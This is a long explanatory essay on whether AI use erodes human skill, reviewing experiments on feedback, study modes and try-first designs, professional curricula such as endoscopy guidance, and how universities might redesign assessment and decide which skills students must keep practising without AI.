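Such a study would have to be large. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.15 takes about 700 people per group, and more after allowing for dropouts and for similarities among students in the same class. Fan's proposal concerns students, so employers would have to run similar tests on junior staff to learn whether they are becoming experts.

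### Harder work sooner

Optimists expect AI to spare juniors the drudgery and let them start on interesting problems. Much routine work teaches little after the first few weeks, and a lawyer's hundredth standard contract may teach her no more than her fiftieth did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment did not fall in occupations where people mostly use AI to complement their own work, so employers have not stopped hiring beginners in those jobs.

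The evidence that AI lets beginners do harder work is stronger than the evidence that they learn from it. The customer-support workers and the Boston Consulting Group consultants both did better with AI, but only the support workers, who used it for months, seemed to learn from it. It is unclear whether juniors who start on advanced work with AI become experts sooner, because nobody seems to have followed them for long enough.

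Juniors may also have little reason to make the effort to learn. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* points out that people who take time to master a subject may fall behind those who focus on producing more with AI. Many employers promote people for early output, such as the number of briefs a lawyer writes, because they assume it reflects growing expertise. With AI, a junior can be promoted without that expertise and then become responsible for checking the AI-assisted work of newer juniors.

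## Which ways of using AI protect skill?

Few schools or employers will give up AI to keep people in practice, so researchers and software companies are looking for ways to use it that do less damage. People often say these methods make them think harder or learn more, but people have been poor judges of how AI affects their learning. A method protects skill if its users do as well without AI as people who never had it, or at least better than people who used AI in the ordinary way. People must also be willing to put up with the time and annoyance it adds.

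### Telling people how much they hand over

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment with 704 adults in the UK. As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the task was arithmetic with fractions. People practised on ten problems, saw the correct answer after each, and then solved six more without AI. One group also practised without AI. The other four groups practised with an assistant that gave hints but had to give the answer if someone explicitly asked for it.

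Two of these four groups also received metacognitive feedback, which is information about how people are going about their learning. After each problem, they read a short note that a language model had written from the record of their requests. It had three parts, headed "How you used the assistant", "What that meant for your practice" and "Something to notice". Someone who had asked for the full answer might read that the assistant had done the working, so they had practised reading a solution rather than producing one. They might then read a question about whether they could have named the first step themselves. The notes did not mark answers as right or wrong or include advice to use the assistant less, because the researchers wanted to see how people would choose to use the information.

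The researchers also tried a reward, alone and together with the notes. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no help or only hints, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
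| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Together, the two groups with feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without it, a difference of a third of a problem on a six-problem test. Feedback made people less likely to keep asking for answers, though it didn't stop them from asking for a first one. After getting one full answer, people asked for the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% of the time without.

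The evidence is promising but thin. Maier and colleagues tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted, and both main results would narrowly miss the conventional threshold for significance on the more usual two-sided test. There was also little loss of skill to prevent, since the group with AI alone did only slightly worse than the group without AI, and that difference could be due to chance. The assistant's design may explain why the difference was so small. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of those in the experiment by Liu and colleagues said they had used AI mainly to get answers. An assistant that starts with a hint and gives the answer on request may therefore protect skill by itself, but the experiment did not compare it with one that gives the answer first.

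People who received the reward used the assistant less, but their test scores were no better and may have been worse. The points were worth no money, which may have affected the result. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, where people paid for help out of their bonuses, nearly doubling the price halved the number of requests.

People who got feedback did as well during practice as those who used AI alone, and reported no more mental effort. But they read only about nine feedback notes and took the test immediately afterwards. People who see a note after every request for a year may stop reading them.

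### Trying the problem first

Research on desirable difficulties suggests that people should attempt a problem before they see any help. *LLMs4All* (2025) describes a mathematics experiment in which people learned most when they tried the problems themselves before reading an AI's explanation. However, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, describes an American college study that found no significant benefit from requiring an attempt before allowing AI. In Spain, university students learned more from a reading task when software decided whether and when they could use AI than when they had unrestricted access, but they did no better than students without AI. The Berlin trial didn't support making students wait for AI either.

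The feedback students get after an attempt may matter as much as the attempt itself. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 199 college students got feedback from GPT-5 on tasks they had worked on. Some immediately saw the correct answer with an explanation, while others got encouragement and hints first. The hints took more mental effort, but the students who saw the answer immediately did better on a later test. This fits the word-pair experiments, in which a wrong guess helped people who then saw the right word. A tutor might do best to require one honest attempt and then give the correct answer with a full explanation.

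Pupils may also need a reason to do the next problem themselves. Researchers added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform in American middle schools. Pupils made a significant gain on the material they had practised only if the platform required three correct answers in a row before they could move on.

People in a hurry may do worse if they try a task themselves before using AI. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time did better on a critical-thinking task if they worked alone before using AI, but people under time pressure did better with AI from the start. These results only cover performance on that task, so they don't show whether trying first preserves skill.

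### Committing to an answer first

At work, an interface can hide the AI's answer until the user records their own. Designers call this and similar interruptions cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites evidence that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. There, three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

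Some other evidence concerns only people's impressions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people whose interface prompted them to question an AI's writing plan said the prompts made them think more critically. Walker and colleagues describe a class of 42 students in which those who had to answer before consulting AI rated it as less credible than those who could use it freely did. The lower rating is an improvement only if the students had trusted AI too much.

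None of these experiments tested people afterwards without AI. There is still a good argument that committing first would preserve skill, because a radiologist who must record her own reading before she sees the AI's keeps reading every scan unaided. Her hospital also gets an ongoing record of her unaided performance without arranging a test, but it loses most of the reading time that the software could have saved. The method doesn't suit every task. Detection software for colonoscopy marks polyps on live video, so a doctor could commit first only by inspecting the bowel twice.

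### Study modes

ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode are settings meant for learning. According to Maier and colleagues, all three emphasise guiding questions and support for the student's own reasoning. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) says that Study Mode goes step by step with questions and hints, while Guided Learning explains a concept gradually and checks the student's understanding with short prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* acknowledges that Study Mode, which runs on custom instructions to the model, can behave inconsistently across conversations.

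OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the company's randomised trial of study mode with more than 300 college students. Before exams in microeconomics and neuroscience, some students could study with it for about 40 minutes, while others used Google and YouTube with AI summaries switched off. Those with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, though technical problems had cut into their study time.

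This is decent evidence that studying with AI can help, as the Middlebury trial also found. It doesn't show that study mode is safer than ordinary ChatGPT, because no group in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT. The evidence for Gemini's guided mode from Sierra Leone has the same limitation. Nobody outside the companies appears to have published a randomised trial of ChatGPT's or Claude's learning mode. OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford on a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students, which is supposed to follow their learning over several months.

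Independent researchers have tested similar designs, with modest results. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 241 German pupils learned no more from a chatbot with added motivational or study-strategy prompts than from the standard version. Eastwood (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, gave 132 programming students one of four assistants. Students were least satisfied with the one that asked guiding questions and could see the full context of their work, and they felt it gave them less support to complete the tasks. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, teachers supplied the tutor that prevented a loss with solutions and likely mistakes, which a general study mode doesn't have.

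Teachers can instead give students rules for using ordinary chatbots. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes an economics course in which 29 students used AI with structured guidance and 28 weren't allowed to use it. The AI class was more engaged and confident, and did equally well in exams. The guidance may have preserved learning, but a comparison of two classes this small could easily miss a loss or a gain in learning.

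Giving students an official AI tutor without changing how they use it may lower their grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in other sections of the same course, and students in the tutor sections participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. About 74% of requests to the tutor sought information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The researchers randomised 30 instructors rather than individual students, so differences in teaching or marking could have affected the size of the difference in grades.

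### Regular work without AI

The most obvious way to keep a skill is to keep using it, and some of Anthropic's engineers already do occasional tasks by hand for this reason. No trial seems to have tested how much unaided practice is enough. In the colonoscopy studies, doctors in both Poland and Japan did about half of the procedures without AI. Detection rates in these unaided procedures fell in Poland but not in Japan. If AI caused the fall in Poland, even doing half of the procedures without AI may not always be enough.

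The cost is easier to estimate. If AI makes someone s times as productive, and she works without it for a share p of her time, her output falls by

p × (1 − 1/s)

If AI doubles a person's output, working without it one day in ten lowers her total output by 5%. The loss rises to 9% if AI makes her ten times as productive. It can't exceed 10%, however good the AI becomes, because she works without it only a tenth of the time.

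Refresher training takes less time, but the results for the Boeing 747 pilots suggest that it may do little good if it covers only familiar problems.

### Planting errors

Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in the work that people review. This would measure reviewers' skill, and it would also give them practice if they soon learned what they had missed. Nobody appears to have run a trial to test whether it keeps people's skills from fading.

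Even as a test, planting errors in work for someone to review requires a lot of errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors on average. With 20 planted errors, her score could easily be between 60% and 95%, so a low score might only be bad luck. With 100, the range narrows to roughly 72% to 88%. An employer could pool results across a team, but then wouldn't know who needs help.

The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that AI makes. If a laboratory plants only wrong sums, its biologists will get good at checking sums but may still accept sixty leaves as sixty independent measurements. Someone competent has to invent realistic mistakes, keep them secret and remove them before anyone acts on the results. Reviewers also spend time on work that the employer already knows is wrong.

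### The endoscopists' curriculum

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has gone further than most professional bodies in setting out what its members should do. In December 2025 it published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. A taskforce of 25 drafted six statements, each of which needed 80% agreement in an anonymous vote of experts. All six passed in the first round.

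| What the society asks for | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Basic competence in standard endoscopy for anyone using AI | 93% |
| A basic understanding of how AI works | 90% |
| Training programmes that include practice on approved systems | 99% |
| Awareness of automation bias and other biases in working with AI | 93% |
| Training not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions | 97% |
| Monitoring of performance before, during and after the introduction of AI | 92% |

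Mori and colleagues make clear that these are expert opinions. They say no direct evidence supports requiring basic competence before trainees use AI, though they think related studies support it indirectly. They also don't recommend when trainees should start using AI. In the small Polish comparison, the three trainees who had learned with detection software later did better without it than the other trainees, which is a reason not to be dogmatic about requiring competence first.

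Monitoring is the most useful requirement for detecting deskilling, but only if clinics measure how well doctors work with the AI software off. Suppose a clinic's doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before it gets the software and in 34% while using it. Those figures could be the same even if the doctors could now find adenomas in only 22% of patients unaided. Mori and colleagues suggest that a washout period, a stretch of work without AI, "might also be needed", and that clinics could consider withdrawing AI if it has unwanted effects.

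For such a check to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, a clinic would need about 800 unaided procedures before it introduced AI and another 800 afterwards. A group of hospitals could do that many, but a single doctor would take far too long. The curriculum sets no minimum number of unaided procedures and no detection rate at which a doctor should stop using AI, so hospitals have to decide for themselves how to act on the results.

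### Switching the safeguard off

Most of these remedies work only if people who would rather have the answer choose to use them. Students have to choose study mode (Common Sense Media, *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode*), and they can turn it off at any point in a conversation (Furze, 2025, *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*).

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave 885 programming students an assistant that offered only hints, with a "See Solution" button beside it. Half of the students pressed the button for at least one of three problems, and 14% pressed it for all three. Students in the lowest quarter of the class were twice as likely to do so as those in the highest. Their reasons included being stuck, running out of time and lacking self-control. These figures may overstate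 how many students would bypass a safeguard they were supposed to keep, because some were merely curious and all had been told they were free to use the button.

Students who want answers can leave a restricted tutor for an unrestricted chatbot. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a university teacher describes building an AI tutor that asks students questions, for a class of about fifteen. The teacher found it excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted answers, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". Some instructors interviewed for *Relying on LLMs* (2026) wanted hints to be the default, but one of them expected answer-seekers to switch to another chatbot. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a tutor that students can't talk into giving more help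 than its rules allow, but warns that refusing too often will drive students back to unguarded chatbots.

The best argument for metacognitive feedback is that the assistant still gives the answer, so people have less reason to leave. Maier and colleagues suggest that companies build such feedback into their ordinary assistants. An assistant might, for example, tell a student that it has just solved their fifth problem of the same kind that week. Companies would have to accept losing some customers who find this irritating.

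Employers have more control than teachers, since they choose the software and can make a safeguard compulsory. A hospital can turn detection software off every Friday or hide its reading until the radiologist has entered hers. But it has to value the skill enough to accept slower work. In the trial by Shen and Tamkin, the few programmers who questioned the assistant's code until they understood it took a few minutes longer than those who pasted it in. An employee whose manager counts only finished tasks has good reason to paste the code without understanding it. Nobody seems to have tested any of these safeguards on people whose pay or promotion depends on how much they produce.

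## What should students have to do without AI?

Teachers have less control than employers over who uses AI, because students do much of their work at home. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) cites research suggesting that 94% of students use generative AI in assessed work. Schools and universities can still decide what students must do under supervision, but they disagree about how much to require and when to introduce AI in a course.

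### Three positions

Some teachers want to keep students from using AI until they know the basics well. Osano calls this "construct before you delegate". Students would first solve problems without AI, then explain the ideas in their own words and have AI criticise the explanation. They would give AI routine work only once they could find errors in its solutions. Osano presents this as an untested proposal. The University of Chicago's law school is trying a simpler version by banning devices in core first-year classes (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*).

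Others want to teach with AI early, because students already use it and will need it at work. Estonia gave nearly 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 free access to ChatGPT. PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország* reports that a complete ban looked unrealistic. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, AI Leap, said in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that younger pupils also use AI on a massive scale. Most of the students who spoke to Fleming and Harrison-Graves's researchers agreed that AI skills would be essential after university, though many also worried about handing too much of their studying over to AI.

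Estonia's first year doesn't show whether the policy works. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a summary of an OpenAI report, says teachers estimated that they saved an average of 1.8 hours a week. The 182 users who rated the pupils' learning app gave it 3.07 out of 5. Neither figure measures learning, and OpenAI warns against treating usage or satisfaction as evidence of it. Schools also ran the programme very differently. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), based on interviews with 33 pupils and teachers at five schools, reports that people at some of the schools couldn't create an account.

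PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, offers broader but weaker evidence. Pupils who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science, though the OECD's Andreas Schleicher says this doesn't show that chatbots were the cause. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports that pupils who had AI write their essays also scored lower, unless lessons had taught them to check its work. Such lessons may help, but schools that teach checking may be better in other ways too. The OECD (2026) concludes that AI can help when clear teaching principles guide its use, but that otherwise students who hand over tasks to it produce better work without learning more.

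The third position is to split assessment in two. *Sydney Uni students will use ChatGPT, so let's teach them how* (Bridgeman and Liu, 2025) describes the University of Sydney's "two-lane approach". In the secure lane, students show what they can do in person, through oral assessments, demonstrations or sometimes exams, and the examiner controls any use of AI. In the open lane, students may use any relevant tool, and teachers can't forbid AI. The University of Bath has a similar system. The Office for Students, England's university regulator, doesn't require two lanes, but its *Making AI work for students* (2026) says that assessments designed to keep AI out will often be the most effective.

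One critic of the two lanes argues in *The off-ramp* that only the secure assessments will count towards a degree, and that this will set back the inclusion of disabled students. Another essay in the series, *The off ramp*, calls the open lane a terrible way to teach AI skills. The split shows teachers where to allow AI, but it leaves open the main question of which skills belong in the secure lane and when students should start using AI. A university could adopt it and still side with either Osano or Estonia, and Osano recommends both kinds of assessment.

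### The proxy problem

Osano points out that an examiner who sets an integral wants to know whether the student understands calculus, not what the integral's value is. Correct working used to be an easy way to tell, because students found it hard to produce without understanding. Osano calls the working a proxy for understanding, and says it no longer serves as one because students can produce it with AI. The same is true of essays and programming homework.

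Suppose half of a class understands a topic. Before AI, 90% of those students hand in a correct solution, and so do 20% of the others, perhaps with a friend's help. The chance that a student with a correct solution understands the topic is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

Suppose the two shares rise to 95% and 90% with AI. The chance then falls to 51%, so the teacher learns almost nothing from marking the work.

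*‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) describes a mathematical economics course that the economist Roberto Serrano taught at Brown University in spring 2026. His 86 students averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm, compared with 65 to 80 in earlier years, even though the exam was harder than usual. For a problem with a much simpler proof, dozens gave the same convoluted argument that ChatGPT produced. Serrano then required students to take the final exam under supervision. Twenty-seven dropped the course or missed the final, including 22 who had scored 100 on the midterm. The remaining 59 averaged about 48, the lowest in the course's history.

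The midterm marks were clearly a poor measure of what most of these students could do alone. It is less clear that AI had stopped them from learning, because the two exams were different and about three times as many students as usual had signed up. Serrano wonders whether the promise of take-home exams attracted the extra students, in which case some might have done badly in any year.

The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes a larger study, of more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university, that supports the same conclusion. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing or programming, and the rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework.

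Software that detects AI text doesn't solve this problem. The Office for Students finds that detectors don't identify AI use reliably, and Osano adds that they are biased against people writing in a second language. They also help little in mathematics, where a correct line of algebra looks the same whoever wrote it. Even a fairly accurate detector would harm honest students. If 500 students write their own essays and it wrongly flags 2% of them, ten students face an accusation they can't easily disprove. Serrano had strong evidence about his class as a whole, but Brown's administrators told him to report each case individually, and individual cases are much harder to prove.

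Even a perfect AI detector would show only whether students had used AI, not whether they understood the work. It would clear a student who had copied from a friend and flag one who had used AI to polish an essay on a subject she understood well.

### What could replace homework and essays

In an oral exam, the examiner can ask a follow-up question as soon as an answer sounds memorised. Phil Gressman, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, replaced his written final with individual oral exams in 2020 and has kept them. He says they gave him a better sense of what students understood (Greenwood, 2026, *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*). His colleague Emily Hammer has students defend their papers in person. She forbids them to use AI to write the papers but tells them she can't enforce the rule (Fortune, 2026).

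The main drawback of oral exams is the time they take. Examining 200 students for twenty minutes each takes about 67 hours, not counting second examiners or resits. Oral exams can also measure the wrong thing. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warn that universities may reward "the gift of the gab" without teaching it. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that marking fluency penalises students who stammer.

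Supervised writing takes much less staff time, because a few people can watch a whole hall. Princeton's faculty voted to put supervisors in every exam room from July 2026, ending a 133-year tradition of unsupervised exams. But Svrluga reports that students can now buy calculators with cameras and AI, and glasses that supply answers unnoticed. The title of Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) quotes Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, who considers such a return a poor way to test students' skills. She has a point, since no student can plan an experiment and clean up a month of messy data in three hours.

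Supervision shows that students did the work, but not that they understood it. Osano cites research in which students could solve most university mathematics exam questions by imitating examples, and others could recite the formal definition of a limit but not use it. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) also finds that students were submitting work they didn't understand before AI.

A third option is to give students a finished piece of work and ask them to explain or repair it. An examiner could hand the biology student a printed analysis that treats her sixty leaves as independent measurements, and ask what, if anything, is wrong. This tests verification competence directly and takes less time than having her do a whole analysis. She would have to be supervised, since an AI might find the error for her. The examiner would also need new errors every year. Some of the analyses would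 need to have no errors, because a student who knows there is a mistake will look harder than she would at work.

None of this means students should stop doing homework. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that universities can secure their assessments without scrapping coursework. But it is hard to get students to do the work themselves. Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at Berkeley, now gives credit for handing in homework on time, whether or not the answers are right. He says marking for correctness "just adds a huge incentive" to use AI, but admits his system isn't very good. Students can still paste in an AI's answers, and if they get no marks for practice, they may not practise at all.

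Osano suggests moving practice into class. Students would work through problems on paper while the teacher watches where they get stuck, and could use AI for more of their explanations outside class. The classwork needs no devices, which helps universities where many students lack a good connection. But it takes up teaching time, so teachers would have to cover less material or rely on students to prepare.

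No university appears to have published a comparison of what its students could do without AI before and after it adopted two-lane assessment. Students may learn more if they know they will have to perform without AI, but so far the better reason for the change is that it makes marks easier to trust.

### Which skills are foundations?

Supervised time is scarce, so teachers have to choose what to use it for. Osano's second principle is that students may safely delegate only work they can verify. On this basis, schools can drop a skill if later judgement doesn't depend on it and someone who lacks it can check the results another way. If judgement does depend on the skill and there is no other check, students should practise it without AI until they are secure in it.

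Either answer can change. We may find that students can build the same judgement without doing the work by hand, and better AI checkers will make it possible to check more results. Many skills also have one part worth keeping and another that students can do without.

Pupils mostly don't need to do long division by hand. If a calculator gives 7,812 ÷ 36 = 217, a pupil can multiply 217 by 36, or notice that 8,000 ÷ 40 is 200. These checks require her to know what division means and how to estimate, so she should learn those without a machine. Osano adds that children build their sense of number through mental arithmetic, which is a reason to withhold calculators at first. But once a pupil understands the method, speed at long division adds little to her later judgement, and research on calculators supports this.

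Writing a loop, an instruction that makes a program repeat a step, is worth learning by hand. Suppose a Python program should add up sales for days 1 to 10, and an AI writes the loop with range(1, 10). The program runs without an error but leaves out day 10, because Python stops at 9. A test with known sales would catch this only if they included a sale on day 10. A student who can trace the loop on paper will see the mistake, and she will need the same skill to follow almost any longer program. She doesn't need to memorise how to write a loop in each language, because she can look that up.

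Choosing a statistical test is the clearest foundation of the four. The biology student needs to understand independent measurements before she plants anything, so that she knows to grow more plants instead of measuring more leaves. She also needs that understanding to check the result reliably. A computer can do the calculation. An exam could describe several experiments and have students choose a test for each one and say what would make it invalid.

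It is harder to decide whether students should have to prove theorems without AI. Lean can check a proof, but people still have to judge whether the theorem applies. For example, a continuous function on an interval that includes both endpoints must reach a maximum. The function 1/x has no maximum on the interval from 0 to 1 if 0 is left out, because it grows without limit as x approaches 0. A student who proves the theorem has to use the condition about endpoints. An engineer might learn as much from a few counterexamples like this one, so she probably needs to do few proofs.

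Mathematics students have more reason to write proofs without AI, since they may have to decide what is worth proving and whether a formal statement means what they intended. It is uncertain how long people will be needed to make these decisions. Borcherds thinks that if AI keeps improving at its present rate, it will surpass human mathematicians at everything within a few years. He no longer knows what to tell students considering a career in mathematics.
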